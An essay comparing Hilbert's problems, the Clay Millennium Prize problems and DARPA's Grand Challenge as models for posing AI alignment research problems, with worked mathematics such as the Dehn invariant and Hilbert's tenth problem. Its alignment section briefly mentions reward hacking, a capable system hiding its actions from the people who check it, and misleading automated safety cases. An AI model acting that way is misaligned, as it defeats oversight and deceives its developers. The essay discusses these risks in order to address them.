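# Steering Research by Problem Lists: Hilbert's Problems, the Millennium Prize Problems and DARPA Challenges as Precedents for AI Alignment

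## Three precedents and the parts of a problem statement

A problem list is a published set of open problems whose author hopes to influence what other people work on. The German mathematician David Hilbert presented the most famous one in 1900. A century later the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, and in 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a public race for driverless vehicles. All three set tasks for other people to solve. Some people who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence would like to do the same with their own unsolved questions. *Open Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hilbert and the Clay Institute as examples to learn from.

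### The three precedents

Hilbert spoke at the Sorbonne on the morning of 8 August 1900, during the Second International Congress of Mathematicians. He had time to present only ten problems. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences published the full list of twenty-three soon afterwards, and an English translation followed in 1902. Grattan-Guinness points out in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* that several entries combine two or more questions, so the list contains more than twenty-three questions. Hilbert discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem of celestial mechanics in his preamble but put neither on the list. He chose the problems himself, after asking his friends Hermann Minkowski and Adolf Hurwitz for their opinions.

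The Clay Institute presented the seven Millennium Prize Problems at the Collège de France on 24 May 2000, with a $7 million prize fund divided equally among them. It chose Paris with Hilbert in mind. *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute's own volume, edited by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, credits the selection to a scientific board made up of Alain Connes, Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten. The board consulted other leading mathematicians, and the institute invited specialists to write up the problems. The institute wanted to record some of the hardest questions mathematicians were already struggling with, whereas the editors describe Hilbert's aim as defining new challenges.

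DARPA's first Grand Challenge took place in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it received 106 applications and that 15 vehicles attempted the 142-mile route. The prize was $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish in less than ten hours. None finished, so DARPA held a second desert race in October 2005, and in 2007 it added an Urban Challenge in a staged city. The race was a proxy for a longer-term aim, which DARPA (2014) described ten years later as vehicles that could replace people in hazardous military work such as supply convoys. The Grand Challenge was a single problem rather than a list, but it belongs beside the other two precedents because DARPA also published the task in advance and left the method to outsiders.

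### Six parts

A problem statement consists of a written question, its definitions, and an acceptance test, meaning whatever the author specifies about what counts as an answer. An organiser may add a judge, who can be a person or a body, as well as a reward and a deadline.

The first problem on Hilbert's list, which concerns the sizes of infinite collections of numbers, shows why a problem statement needs both a question and definitions. Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, begins with a definition from Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, that two collections are equivalent if each number in one can be paired with exactly one number in the other, with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers are equivalent, since each whole number pairs with its double, but the whole numbers and the real numbers (all the points on a line) are not. Hilbert then asked for a proof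 that every infinite collection of real numbers is equivalent either to the whole numbers or to the entire line. The definition turns a vague remark about infinity into a question precise enough for a reader to work out what a counterexample would be, namely an infinite collection of real numbers that is equivalent to neither.

An acceptance test is the procedure that decides whether a proposed solution counts. Hilbert wrote none for his individual problems. He relied on the standard he thought should hold throughout mathematics, a proof in finitely many steps from exactly stated assumptions, and left his colleagues to apply it. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022, text dated September 2018), a solution must normally appear in a refereed publication, withstand two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the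 institute examines it in detail. DARPA could time its entrants. As defined in its *Grand Challenge Rules* of April 2003, a vehicle's time ran from its departure signal until it had cleared the arrival line. Officials could adjust that time only as the rules prescribed, and any vehicle that crossed the edge of the marked corridor was disqualified.

Someone still has to apply the test. The Clay Institute keeps that authority to itself. DARPA appointed a Chief Judge, who had the last word on the rules and could change them at any time. The judge had this power because DARPA wanted vehicles that navigate intelligently, and its organisers foresaw that an extremely large machine might drive in a straight line and crush whatever stood in its way. Such a machine could pass a timed test without navigating intelligently, and a judge with discretion could exclude it. Hilbert's list had no judge. It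 also had no closing date, as Jeremy Gray notes in his history of mathematical prizes, which opens the volume by Carlson and colleagues.

An inducement prize is money or honour promised in advance for a stated result, rather than awarded for past work. Hilbert promised no reward for solving his problems. The Clay Institute offers a million dollars per problem, with no time limit. DARPA offered a single prize to one team in a race held on one day, and promised to repeat the race about once a year until a team won or DARPA's authority from Congress expired in September 2007.

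Deadlines suit organisers who can roughly estimate how long the work will take, and few people can do that in mathematics. Eighteenth-century academies usually allowed eighteen months to two years for their prize questions. In the nineteenth century, the Paris and Berlin academies repeatedly had no acceptable entry by the closing date. Gray thinks Hilbert's list would have produced little at first under a two-year limit.

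| Part | Hilbert, 1900 | Clay Institute, 2000 | DARPA, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Twenty-three, some very broad | Seven | One |
| Definitions | For some problems | An official description of each problem | A section of the rules, plus a data file for the route |
| Acceptance test | Only the general standard of proof | Publication, two years of scrutiny, general acceptance, examination | Finishing the route within ten hours |
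| Judge | None | The institute | The Chief Judge |
| Reward | None promised | $1 million per problem | $1 million for the fastest finisher |
| Deadline | None | None | 13 March 2004, with repeats if nobody won |

Mathematicians can now use Lean as another acceptance test. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. It accepts a proof only if each line follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms, definitions and results already proved, so it catches gaps that a tired referee might miss. The computer helps less with formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language. If the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one, which is called misformalisation, the proof may be flawless but prove something other than what was intended. Lean can therefore do much of the referee's work on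 a proof, but someone still has to read the definitions to check that they have the intended meaning.

### What it means to steer research

A problem list steers research if it leads researchers to work on something they would not have worked on without it. This is hard to demonstrate because no one can observe what they would have done otherwise. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's, but number theorists already knew it well before either list existed, so a mathematician working on it might have done so anyway. DARPA's race plainly did bring teams into the desert, but DARPA conceded in its retrospective that the effect on the technology was not easy to quantify.

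One way a list could steer research is by drawing attention to a problem. *Open Problems* argues that a public definition can bring a problem to people able to make progress on it, and that a reward can persuade them to work on it instead of something else. DARPA chose a prize partly to reach beyond the existing community of autonomous-vehicle researchers. More than 100 teams came forward for the 2004 challenge, while the agency had expected perhaps half a dozen, according to a Scientific American passage that DARPA reprinted for Congress. This is decent evidence that the prize drew attention, although some of those teams may already have been building robots.

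A problem statement also gets many people to work on the same formulation. Without one, researchers on a broad topic tend to choose the version that suits their own methods, and their results may be hard to combine. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider a paper that does not address the specific questions in the official description, even if the paper deals with closely related science. DARPA put every vehicle on the same course, which let it compare a large number of competing technologies directly. However, if the shared formulation is a bad one, it misdirects everyone who works on it.

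Lists can also make success recognisable, so that researchers know when to stop and outsiders know whom to credit. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* reports that several books and websites each had a slightly different view of which of Hilbert's problems were solved. The Clay problems raise no such doubt, partly because awarding a million-dollar prize requires a clear test of whether a problem has been solved. Hilbert's twenty-third problem offers no such test, since it asks for the further development of the methods of the calculus of variations.

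The record does not show that more parts make a better list. Hilbert supplied almost nothing except questions, yet Gray, writing in the Clay Institute's own book, calls his list the most successful attempt to set problems that would lead to new work. A Scientific American writer at first found the list sloppy but later came to think that some of the untidiness had been useful, because it pushed mathematicians to find out what the right questions were.

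### AI alignment and its outside solvers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. A system can learn to earn that score in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Worse cases are conceivable, such as a highly capable system that hides what it is doing from the people who check it. The UK government's AI Security Institute thinks today's training and control methods will probably be insufficient for future systems.

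Much of the expertise that might help with alignment belongs to people who have never worked on it. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore wants to write problems that such people can solve without sharing the team's background. The team takes a proposed method for aligning a system and sketches a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify and tries to restate them as well-defined subproblems within established fields such as theoretical computer science. A specialist could then solve one subproblem without mastering the whole argument. The team believes that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment. It also admits that many entries on its own list are not yet concrete enough to work on.

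The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project backs the idea with a fund of over £27 million and makes grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of Lean, Irving (2025) sought experts in complexity theory and software verification, including people new to alignment. The project's main questions are still broad, however. It asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Compared with Hilbert's question about infinite collections, both lack clear definitions and a test for an answer. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who advises the project, acknowledges that the goals may be simple to state but that making them concrete still needs a great deal of research.

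The solvers can be AI systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models could help to align themselves, and Anthropic has since set AI agents to propose and test remedies for alignment failures. An automated researcher working largely without human direction depends heavily on the problem statement. David Demitri Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI can take over a research task, including a clear specification and an easy way to verify the output.

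Verification that takes little effort is the harder part to supply. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases and persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. A mathematician worried that a proof is misleading can check it with Lean. The UK AI Security Institute suspects that full formal verification of AI systems may be too hard, and it hopes to combine partial proofs with experiments instead.

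## What makes a problem well posed

Hilbert opened his 1900 lecture by discussing what makes a good mathematical problem. He admitted that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because the value depends on what mathematics eventually gains from it. He still thought that, in general, a good problem is clear, difficult without being hopeless, and possible to settle one way or the other.

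### Hilbert's criteria

Hilbert took his test of clarity from "an old French mathematician", who held that a theory is complete only when its author can explain it to the first man he meets on the street. Hilbert demanded this clarity even more of a problem, reasoning that a clear question attracts people to work on it and a complicated one drives them away.

Hilbert also thought a problem should be hard enough to entice mathematicians, "yet not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Nobody had proved it by 1900, but Ernst Kummer had invented ideal numbers while trying, and the theory that grew out of them had become central to number theory.

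Hilbert also believed that every definite problem has an "exact settlement", which may be an answer to the question or a proof that no solution is possible. For centuries people tried to use only a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle. No such construction exists, and Hilbert regarded the proof of this as a fully satisfactory solution, "although in another sense than that originally intended". He gave another example from physics. After inventors had failed to build a perpetual motion machine, physicists asked how the forces of nature must be related if such a machine is impossible, and this question led them to the law of conservation of energy.

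Hilbert said that every mathematician shared his belief but nobody had proved it. It was too optimistic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent, explicitly given system of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. The Simons Foundation's history *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026) describes this as a fatal blow to Hilbert's goal of complete knowledge. A precise question can therefore lack an answer under the assumptions its author had in mind. Cantor's question about infinite collections is an example. Mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms cannot decide it, but they still disagree about whether that proof settles the question.

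### A definition

A problem is well posed if every term in it has a fixed meaning, people agree beforehand on what would count as an answer (including a negative one), and all the readings its wording permits give the same answer. Hilbert did not state this definition, but authors can use it to check, before publishing a problem, whether the problem meets his demand for a definite settlement.

The conditions can fail separately. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a "process" for deciding whether an equation has whole-number solutions, but he posed it decades before anyone defined the term. The terms of Cantor's question were well defined, but mathematicians had not agreed what to conclude if the axioms left it open. The twenty-first problem, about differential equations, has opposite answers depending on whether it is read loosely or strictly.

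A problem can be well posed even if a passer-by in the street couldn't follow it, which was Hilbert's test of clarity. His own fourteenth problem takes about a page of definitions to state. But the question is whether a certain kind of algebraic system always has a finite set of building blocks, so a single counterexample settles it, and Masayoshi Nagata found one in 1959. Conversely, a request to develop a branch of mathematics further is easy to understand but can never be completed.

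Whether a problem is well posed is also separate from how important it is. Hilbert described Fermat's problem as "very special and apparently unimportant", while his sixth problem, on axioms for physics, concerned a whole science and had no defined end. Well-posed problems vary widely in difficulty. One of Hilbert's students solved the third problem within the year, whereas the Riemann hypothesis, which is just as precise, is still open 126 years later.

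The phrase "well posed" also has a technical sense, due to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, that applies to differential equations. A problem is well posed in this sense if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Calculating how a hot metal bar will cool meets these conditions. Calculating the bar's past temperature from its present temperature does not, because a tiny error in measurement can produce an enormous error in the result. Hadamard's conditions describe the behaviour of an equation, whereas the broader definition concerns the wording of a question, so a question about the backward calculation can still be well posed in the broader sense. For example, whether the calculation magnifies small errors without limit is a definite question, and the answer is yes.

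### The third problem

Anyone can cut a polygon into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert's third problem concerns the same operation on solids. Euclid proved that two tetrahedra, which are pyramids with triangular bases, have equal volumes if their bases have equal areas and their heights are equal. His proof needed a limiting argument with ever smaller pieces. Carl Friedrich Gauss regretted this in two letters, and Hilbert suspected that no proof by finite cutting was possible. He asked mathematicians to confirm this by specifying two tetrahedra with equal bases and equal heights that cannot be cut into matching pieces. This also had to be impossible if one first added matching tetrahedra to both solids and then cut up the enlarged solids.

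Every term in this question had a fixed meaning in 1900, and Hilbert stated what would count as success. A method for cutting any such pair into matching pieces would have proved his suspicion wrong, and would have been just as easy to recognise.

Hilbert's student Max Dehn found the answer so quickly that a footnote to the printed lecture reports it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hilbert problems*, which describes the state of the list in 1998, even dates Dehn's solution to before the lecture. It also credits an 1896 paper by Raoul Bricard, although its argument was incomplete.

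Dehn's idea was to find a quantity, other than volume, that cutting and reassembling cannot change. Each edge of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, has a length ℓ and a dihedral angle θ, which is the angle inside the solid between the two faces that meet there. Measure angles in radians, so that π is a half-turn. Then choose a function f that assigns a number to every angle and obeys two rules:

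f(α + β) = f(α) + f(β)  and  f(π) = 0

For this choice of f, the Dehn invariant D of the polyhedron is the sum of ℓ × f(θ) over all its edges. Textbooks usually write the invariant with a tensor product, which covers all choices of f at once, but one well-chosen f is enough here.

When someone cuts up a solid, the invariants of the pieces add up to the invariant of the whole. There are four cases to check:

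- A cut across an edge divides its length into ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and leaves the angle alone. The contributions ℓ₁f(θ) and ℓ₂f(θ) add up to the old ℓf(θ).
- A cut along an edge divides its angle into θ₁ and θ₂ and leaves the length alone. The first rule for f makes the contributions add up again.
- A cut through the middle of a face creates new edges there. The angles on the two sides add up to π, so together they contribute ℓf(π) = 0.
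- Where cuts meet inside the solid, the angles around a new edge add up to 2π, or to π if the edge lies on the flat side of a neighbouring piece. The contribution is again 0.

Moving a piece changes neither its lengths nor its angles. Two solids that consist of matching pieces must therefore have the same D.

A cube has twelve edges, each with length a and dihedral angle π/2. Since f(π/2) + f(π/2) = f(π) = 0, the value f(π/2) must be 0, so D = 12a × 0 = 0. This holds for a cube of any size and for every permitted f.

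A regular tetrahedron, whose four faces are equilateral triangles, has six edges of the same length b. Its dihedral angle θ has cosine 1/3, which makes it about 70.5 degrees. Hence D = 6b × f(θ), and it remains to determine whether f(θ) can be nonzero. If θ were a rational multiple of π, f(θ) would have to be 0. For example, if 5θ equalled 2π, then 5f(θ) would equal 2f(π), which is 0.

The cosines of θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on rule this out. They obey the identity cos((n+1)θ) = 2 cos θ cos(nθ) − cos((n−1)θ), and with cos θ = 1/3 the first three are 1/3, −7/9 and −23/27. Each cos(nθ) is a whole number aₙ divided by 3ⁿ, where a₀ = a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − 9aₙ₋₁. Because 3 does not divide a₁, it does not divide any later aₙ, so the fraction never reduces to a whole number. But if some multiple of θ were a multiple of π, its cosine would be 1 or −1. So θ is not a rational multiple of π, and setting f(θ)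 = 1 does not conflict with f(π) = 0. Any particular way of cutting up the solids involves only finitely many other angles, so we can assign their values one at a time, using the value the addition rule forces if there is one and 0 otherwise.

With this f, the regular tetrahedron has D = 6b and the cube has D = 0, so nobody can cut the tetrahedron into finitely many flat-faced pieces and reassemble them as a cube, even one of the same volume.

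Popular summaries usually stop here, but Hilbert asked about two tetrahedra, and the same f works for a suitable pair. A regular octahedron, the solid with eight triangular faces, with edges of length 1 can be cut into four identical tetrahedra along two planes that share a long diagonal and each pass through four corners. Each quarter has an equilateral triangle as a face and the same volume as a regular tetrahedron with edge 1, so the two have equal bases and equal heights, as Hilbert required. The octahedron's twelve edges all have dihedral angle π − θ, and f(π − θ) = 0 − 1 = −1, so its invariant is −12. Each quarter therefore has invariant −3, while the regular tetrahedron has 6. Adding matching tetrahedra to both solids changes both invariants by the same amount, so the gap of 9 remains and the more generous method fails as well.

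An author can use the definition to check that a question is exact, but not that it is the right question. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), a status report on all of Hilbert's problems, states the third problem for polyhedra of "different volumes", apparently a slip for equal ones. The misprinted question is also well posed, but it is trivial, because cutting and reassembling a polyhedron never changes its total volume.

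### The seventh and seventeenth problems

A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. All other numbers, such as π, are transcendental. In his seventh problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that a^b is always "a transcendental or at least an irrational number" when a is algebraic and b is algebraic but irrational, as in 2^√2.

The wording of Hilbert's seventh problem has two flaws. It allows the base a to be 0 or 1, even though 1 to any power is still 1. It also asks for a proof that the result is transcendental "or at least" irrational, which leaves unclear how strong a result Hilbert wanted. Neither flaw did any harm, because everyone knows to exclude 0 and 1, and every transcendental number is irrational. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved transcendence, the stronger version, in 1934.

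Hilbert was less reliable at judging how hard the problem would be. In the lecture he called it very difficult and expected it to require entirely new methods. According to a well-known anecdote, usually traced to the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, Hilbert told an audience around 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that the youngest people present might see one of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody in the room would see a proof for 2 raised to the power √2. The proofs came in the opposite order. Gelfond and Schneider published theirs while Hilbert was still alive, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis remained open until November 2026. The story depends on one listener's memory, but if it is accurate, Hilbert ranked the three problems' difficulty backwards even though he knew exactly what would count as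 a solution to each.

The seventeenth problem concerns polynomials that never take a negative value, whatever real numbers one substitutes for the variables. A sum of squares obviously has this property. Hilbert had already shown that the converse fails, since some never-negative polynomials are not sums of squares of polynomials. He asked whether each of them can at least be written as a quotient, with a sum of squares above the line and another below. An example that Theodore Motzkin published in the 1960s makes the distinction concrete:

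M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least as large as their geometric mean, which is x²y². Now suppose that M were a sum of squares of polynomials. M has degree 6 and equals 1 whenever x or y is 0, so each of these polynomials could contain only a constant and terms in xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term of the sum would then come entirely from squaring the xy terms, and its coefficient could not be negative. In M it is −3, so M is not a sum of squares. But multiplying M by (x² + y²)² gives

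x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)²

which is one, as multiplying out the first bracket shows. M is therefore a quotient of the kind Hilbert had in mind.

Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every never-negative polynomial is such a quotient. The problem meets the definition because a single never-negative polynomial without such a quotient would have settled it just as conclusively in the negative. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces to it both the theory of formally real fields and Albrecht Pfister's later theorem that a never-negative polynomial in d variables is a sum of at most 2ᵈ squares of quotients of polynomials.

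### All twenty-three problems

Sorting the whole list takes some judgement. The table below classifies an entry with several questions by its main one. A problem counts as well posed as printed even if it needs a correction that every reader would make. For example, the English translation of the eighth problem states Goldbach's conjecture as "every integer is a sum of two primes", which is false for 11; the conjecture is about even numbers. "Meaning settled later" covers problems whose terms, permitted methods or acceptable answers mathematicians had to work out after 1900, and in some cases still dispute. A programme is a direction of work, listed as a problem, that no single result would complete.

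Much of the imprecision in Hilbert's problems was unavoidable. *David Hilbert's 23 Fundamental Problems*, in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics archive, points out that Hilbert wrote before mathematicians had the standard axioms of set theory, the concept of a topological space or the modern account of computation. Some of the imprecision may have been deliberate. Jeremy Gray told the Simons Foundation that if he were Hilbert's lawyer he would argue that the vague entries are "vague for a purpose".

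The statuses follow the foundation's June 2026 revision, with one correction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge made with Anthropic's AI system Claude and released in November 2026.

| Class | Problem | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Well posed as printed | 3. Cutting up tetrahedra | Solved (1900) |
| Well posed as printed | 7. Transcendence of certain powers | Solved (1934) |
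| Well posed as printed | 8. Riemann hypothesis and other questions about primes | Riemann hypothesis proved (2026); Goldbach and twin primes open |
| Well posed as printed | 14. Finite building blocks for certain algebraic systems | Solved: they do not always exist (1959) |
| Well posed as printed | 17. Never-negative polynomials and squares | Solved (1927) |
| Well posed as printed | 18. Symmetry groups, tilings and dense packings | Solved in stages (1910, 1928, 1998), with packing only for spheres |
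| Well posed as printed | 19. Smoothness of solutions in the calculus of variations | Solved, though accounts differ on when |
| Meaning settled later | 1. Continuum hypothesis | Usual axioms cannot decide it; disputed whether that is an answer |
| Meaning settled later | 2. Consistency of arithmetic | Disputed |
| Meaning settled later | 5. Continuous groups without calculus | Solved on the usual reading (early 1950s); a broader reading open |
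| Meaning settled later | 9. General reciprocity law | Partly solved; disputed |
| Meaning settled later | 10. Procedure for whole-number equations | Solved: none exists (1970) |
| Meaning settled later | 11. Quadratic forms over number fields | Solved for some cases |
| Meaning settled later | 12. Extension of Kronecker's theorem | Open |
| Meaning settled later | 13. Seventh-degree equations | Solved for continuous functions (1957); open for algebraic ones |
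| Meaning settled later | 20. Existence of solutions to boundary-value problems | Many cases solved; disputed |
| Meaning settled later | 21. Differential equations with given monodromy | Solved; the answer depends on the reading |
| Meaning settled later | 22. Uniformisation | Solved for one variable (1907); otherwise open |
| Programme | 4. Geometries in which straight lines are shortest | Too vague to settle; disputed |
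| Programme | 6. Axioms for physics | Done for some branches |
| Programme | 15. Rigorous basis for Schubert's counting methods | Disputed |
| Programme | 16. Shapes of algebraic curves and surfaces | Open |
| Programme | 23. Further development of the calculus of variations | No defined end |

All seven problems in the well-posed group now have an answer to their main question, while none of the five programmes has an undisputed one. This is weaker evidence for the value of precise wording than it looks, because by definition a programme cannot be finished, and a question's precision is easier to see once somebody has answered it cleanly.

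The boundaries are also debatable. A strict reader would remove the eighth and eighteenth problems, which include open-ended requests (Hilbert wanted the densest packing for solids of any given form), and the nineteenth, because its proof depends on which functions one accepts as solutions. A lenient reader might add the tenth, eleventh and twenty-first, because later mathematicians mostly agreed on what to ask. Between four and ten of the twenty-three were therefore well posed in 1900. Grattan-Guinness also separates problems from programmes differently. He doubts that the second, sixth, fifteenth and twenty-third are problems in the proper sense, but raises no such doubt about the fourth or sixteenth.

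Authorities disagree even more about which problems mathematicians have solved. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits Aleksei Pogorelov with a final solution of the fourth problem in 1973, while the Simons Foundation considers the problem too vague to have a final solution. The encyclopedia also lists the ninth as solved by Artin in 1927, but his law covers only abelian extensions of number fields, and the foundation does not consider the problem fully solved. MacTutor counts the thirteenth and twentieth as solved by consensus, but lists the solution of the eighteenth as only partly accepted because its proof relied on a computer.

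The totals therefore differ, with the Simons Foundation listing seven problems as resolved without qualification, MacTutor ten, and the encyclopedia eleven as of 1998. Updating the encyclopedia's count for the sphere-packing proof and the Riemann hypothesis gives thirteen, so the number of solved problems lies between seven and thirteen. The three sources agree on only six: the third, seventh, tenth, fourteenth, seventeenth and twenty-first. The Simons Foundation's own count has also changed. Its older list from around 2020, *Hilbert’s Problems*, marked only ten entries as "unresolved", leaving thirteen unmarked. By 2026 the foundation had replaced that single mark with labels such as "resolved for some cases" and "it's complicated", but no solution had been overturned.

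## Problems whose meaning had to be settled first

Authorities disagree about how many of Hilbert's problems have been solved, partly because several questions that looked exact in 1900 turned out not to be. A question can be ill posed because it contains an undefined term, because the accepted assumptions do not determine its answer, or because it can be read in ways that lead to different answers.

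### A missing definition

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients whose solutions must also be integers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but x² − 3y² = 2 has none, because a square never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Different equations need different tricks, and in his tenth problem Hilbert asked for a single process that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

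Half of such a process is easy, because a clerk can try every combination of whole numbers in order of size and will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and the clerk never learns that no solution exists.

Hilbert's wording was good enough for a positive answer, because if someone had found a process, other mathematicians could have followed its steps and agreed that it worked. A negative answer is a claim about every possible process, including those nobody has thought of, so proving it required a definition that covered them all. Hilbert probably saw no need for such a definition. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (Koymans and Pagano, 2026) describes his optimism about the tenth problem as part of a general hope of mechanising mathematics.

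In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently defined what counts as a mechanical procedure. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions. No proof can show that a precise definition matches an intuitive idea, but the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same procedures, which is a large part of why mathematicians trust them.

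Turing's definition made it possible to prove that no procedure can perform certain tasks. One such task is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a machine H could always do this. One could then build a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D runs forever if P stops, and stops if P runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, so H cannot exist.

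Hilbert's problem could now be stated precisely as whether there is a Turing machine that takes any Diophantine equation and prints "yes" if it has a solution and "no" otherwise. To prove that there is none, mathematicians tried to translate the behaviour of programs into equations. They call a set of whole numbers Diophantine if some polynomial equation containing a parameter a has a whole-number solution exactly when a belongs to the set. The even numbers are Diophantine because of the equation a = 2x. The whole numbers from zero upwards are also Diophantine, because each is a sum of four squares and no negative number is.

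Martin Davis conjectured around 1950 that every set a Turing machine can list is Diophantine. If so, some equation with a parameter n has a solution exactly when program number n stops. A process that could decide whether any given equation has a solution could then also decide which programs stop, which Turing had proved impossible.

The hard part was expressing rapid growth. By 1960 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson could do the translation if they allowed unknowns as exponents, as in 2ˣ + y² = z. To remove the unknown exponents, they needed an ordinary polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when b = 2ᵃ. Robinson had discovered that any Diophantine relation with roughly exponential growth would be enough, but nobody could find one for twenty years. According to Koymans and Pagano, many mathematicians doubted that any existed.

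Yuri Matiyasevich found one in 1970, using the Fibonacci numbers. Later versions of the proof use Pell equations, such as x² − 3y² = 1. The values of y that solve this equation, starting from zero, are

0, 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2911, 10864, …

Each number is nearly four times the one before, so a number's position in the list acts like an exponent. Write yₙ for the value at position n, counting from y₀ = 0. The proof has to express the position n with polynomial equations, and it can use divisibility to do this. For example, y₂ = 4, and the first positive number in the list divisible by 4² = 16 is y₈ = 10864, whose position is 8 = 2 × y₂. In general, yₘ² divides yₙ exactly when m × yₘ divides n. Since "u divides v" means that v = ut for some whole number t, an equation between values in the list can give information about a position.

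This last step completed the proof that Hilbert's process does not exist. It also showed that such a process would have mechanically settled Goldbach's conjecture and many others like it. A program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so there is an explicit equation that has a solution exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

With the definition in place, mathematicians could also ask how many unknowns make the problem impossible. Sun (2026), in *On Diophantine equations over the integer rings of quadratic fields*, recalls an earlier proof that no procedure works even for equations with eleven unknowns. Koymans and Pagano report that most experts expect a procedure to exist for two unknowns.

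The same question makes sense for other number systems, such as the Gaussian integers a + b√−1, where a and b are whole numbers. If some polynomial equation over the larger system picks out the ordinary whole numbers inside it, the impossibility carries over. Jan Denef found such equations for many systems, again using Pell equations, but the method did not work for all of them. Bjorn Poonen showed in 2002 that an elliptic curve, which has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, could be used instead. The curve had to have rank 1, which roughly means that a single solution generates infinitely many others, and the rank had to stay 1 when solutions from the larger system were allowed. Nobody could guarantee that a suitable curve always existed. Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin came close in 2010, but had to assume the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's seven problems.

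Koymans and Pagano removed the assumption in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024). They proved that no procedure can decide whether equations have solutions in an infinite number system built from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying, whichever such system one chooses. In January 2025, Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman gave a different proof for the central case, the integers of every number field. Sun has since shown that the problem remains impossible in systems like the Gaussian integers even when equations are limited to sixteen unknowns. *The first-order theory of the ring of integers of any abelian extension* (2026) proves that a harder task, deciding every statement of elementary logic about such a system, is impossible for another large family.

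The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that a procedure does exist for the system of all algebraic integers together. Koymans and Pagano's theorem doesn't cover the rational numbers, because no finite collection of fractions generates all the others by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

### An undetermined answer

Hilbert's first problem asks for a proof of the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. In 1900 mathematicians had no list of the assumptions about infinite sets that such a proof could use.

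They got one partly because Hilbert also asked, in the same problem, for an arrangement of the real numbers in which every part of the collection has a first member. Their usual order does not work, since there is no smallest number greater than zero. He hoped for a direct proof that such an arrangement exists, "perhaps by actually giving an arrangement". In 1904 Ernst Zermelo proved that one exists without giving it. His proof assumed that one can choose a member from each of infinitely many sets at once, even without a rule for choosing. Several leading mathematicians objected, and in 1908 Zermelo published a list of axioms for set theory, partly to defend the proof. With a few later additions, these are the axioms most mathematicians use today.

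In work published in 1940, Gödel proved that these axioms cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, provided they are consistent. He started from a universe of sets that satisfies the axioms and kept only the sets that can be defined, stage by stage, from sets at earlier stages. The sets he kept still satisfy every axiom. Each real number among them appears at a stage that has no more stages before it than there are whole numbers. The collection of all such stages has the next infinite size after the whole numbers, so the set of real numbers can be no larger than that, and no set has a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

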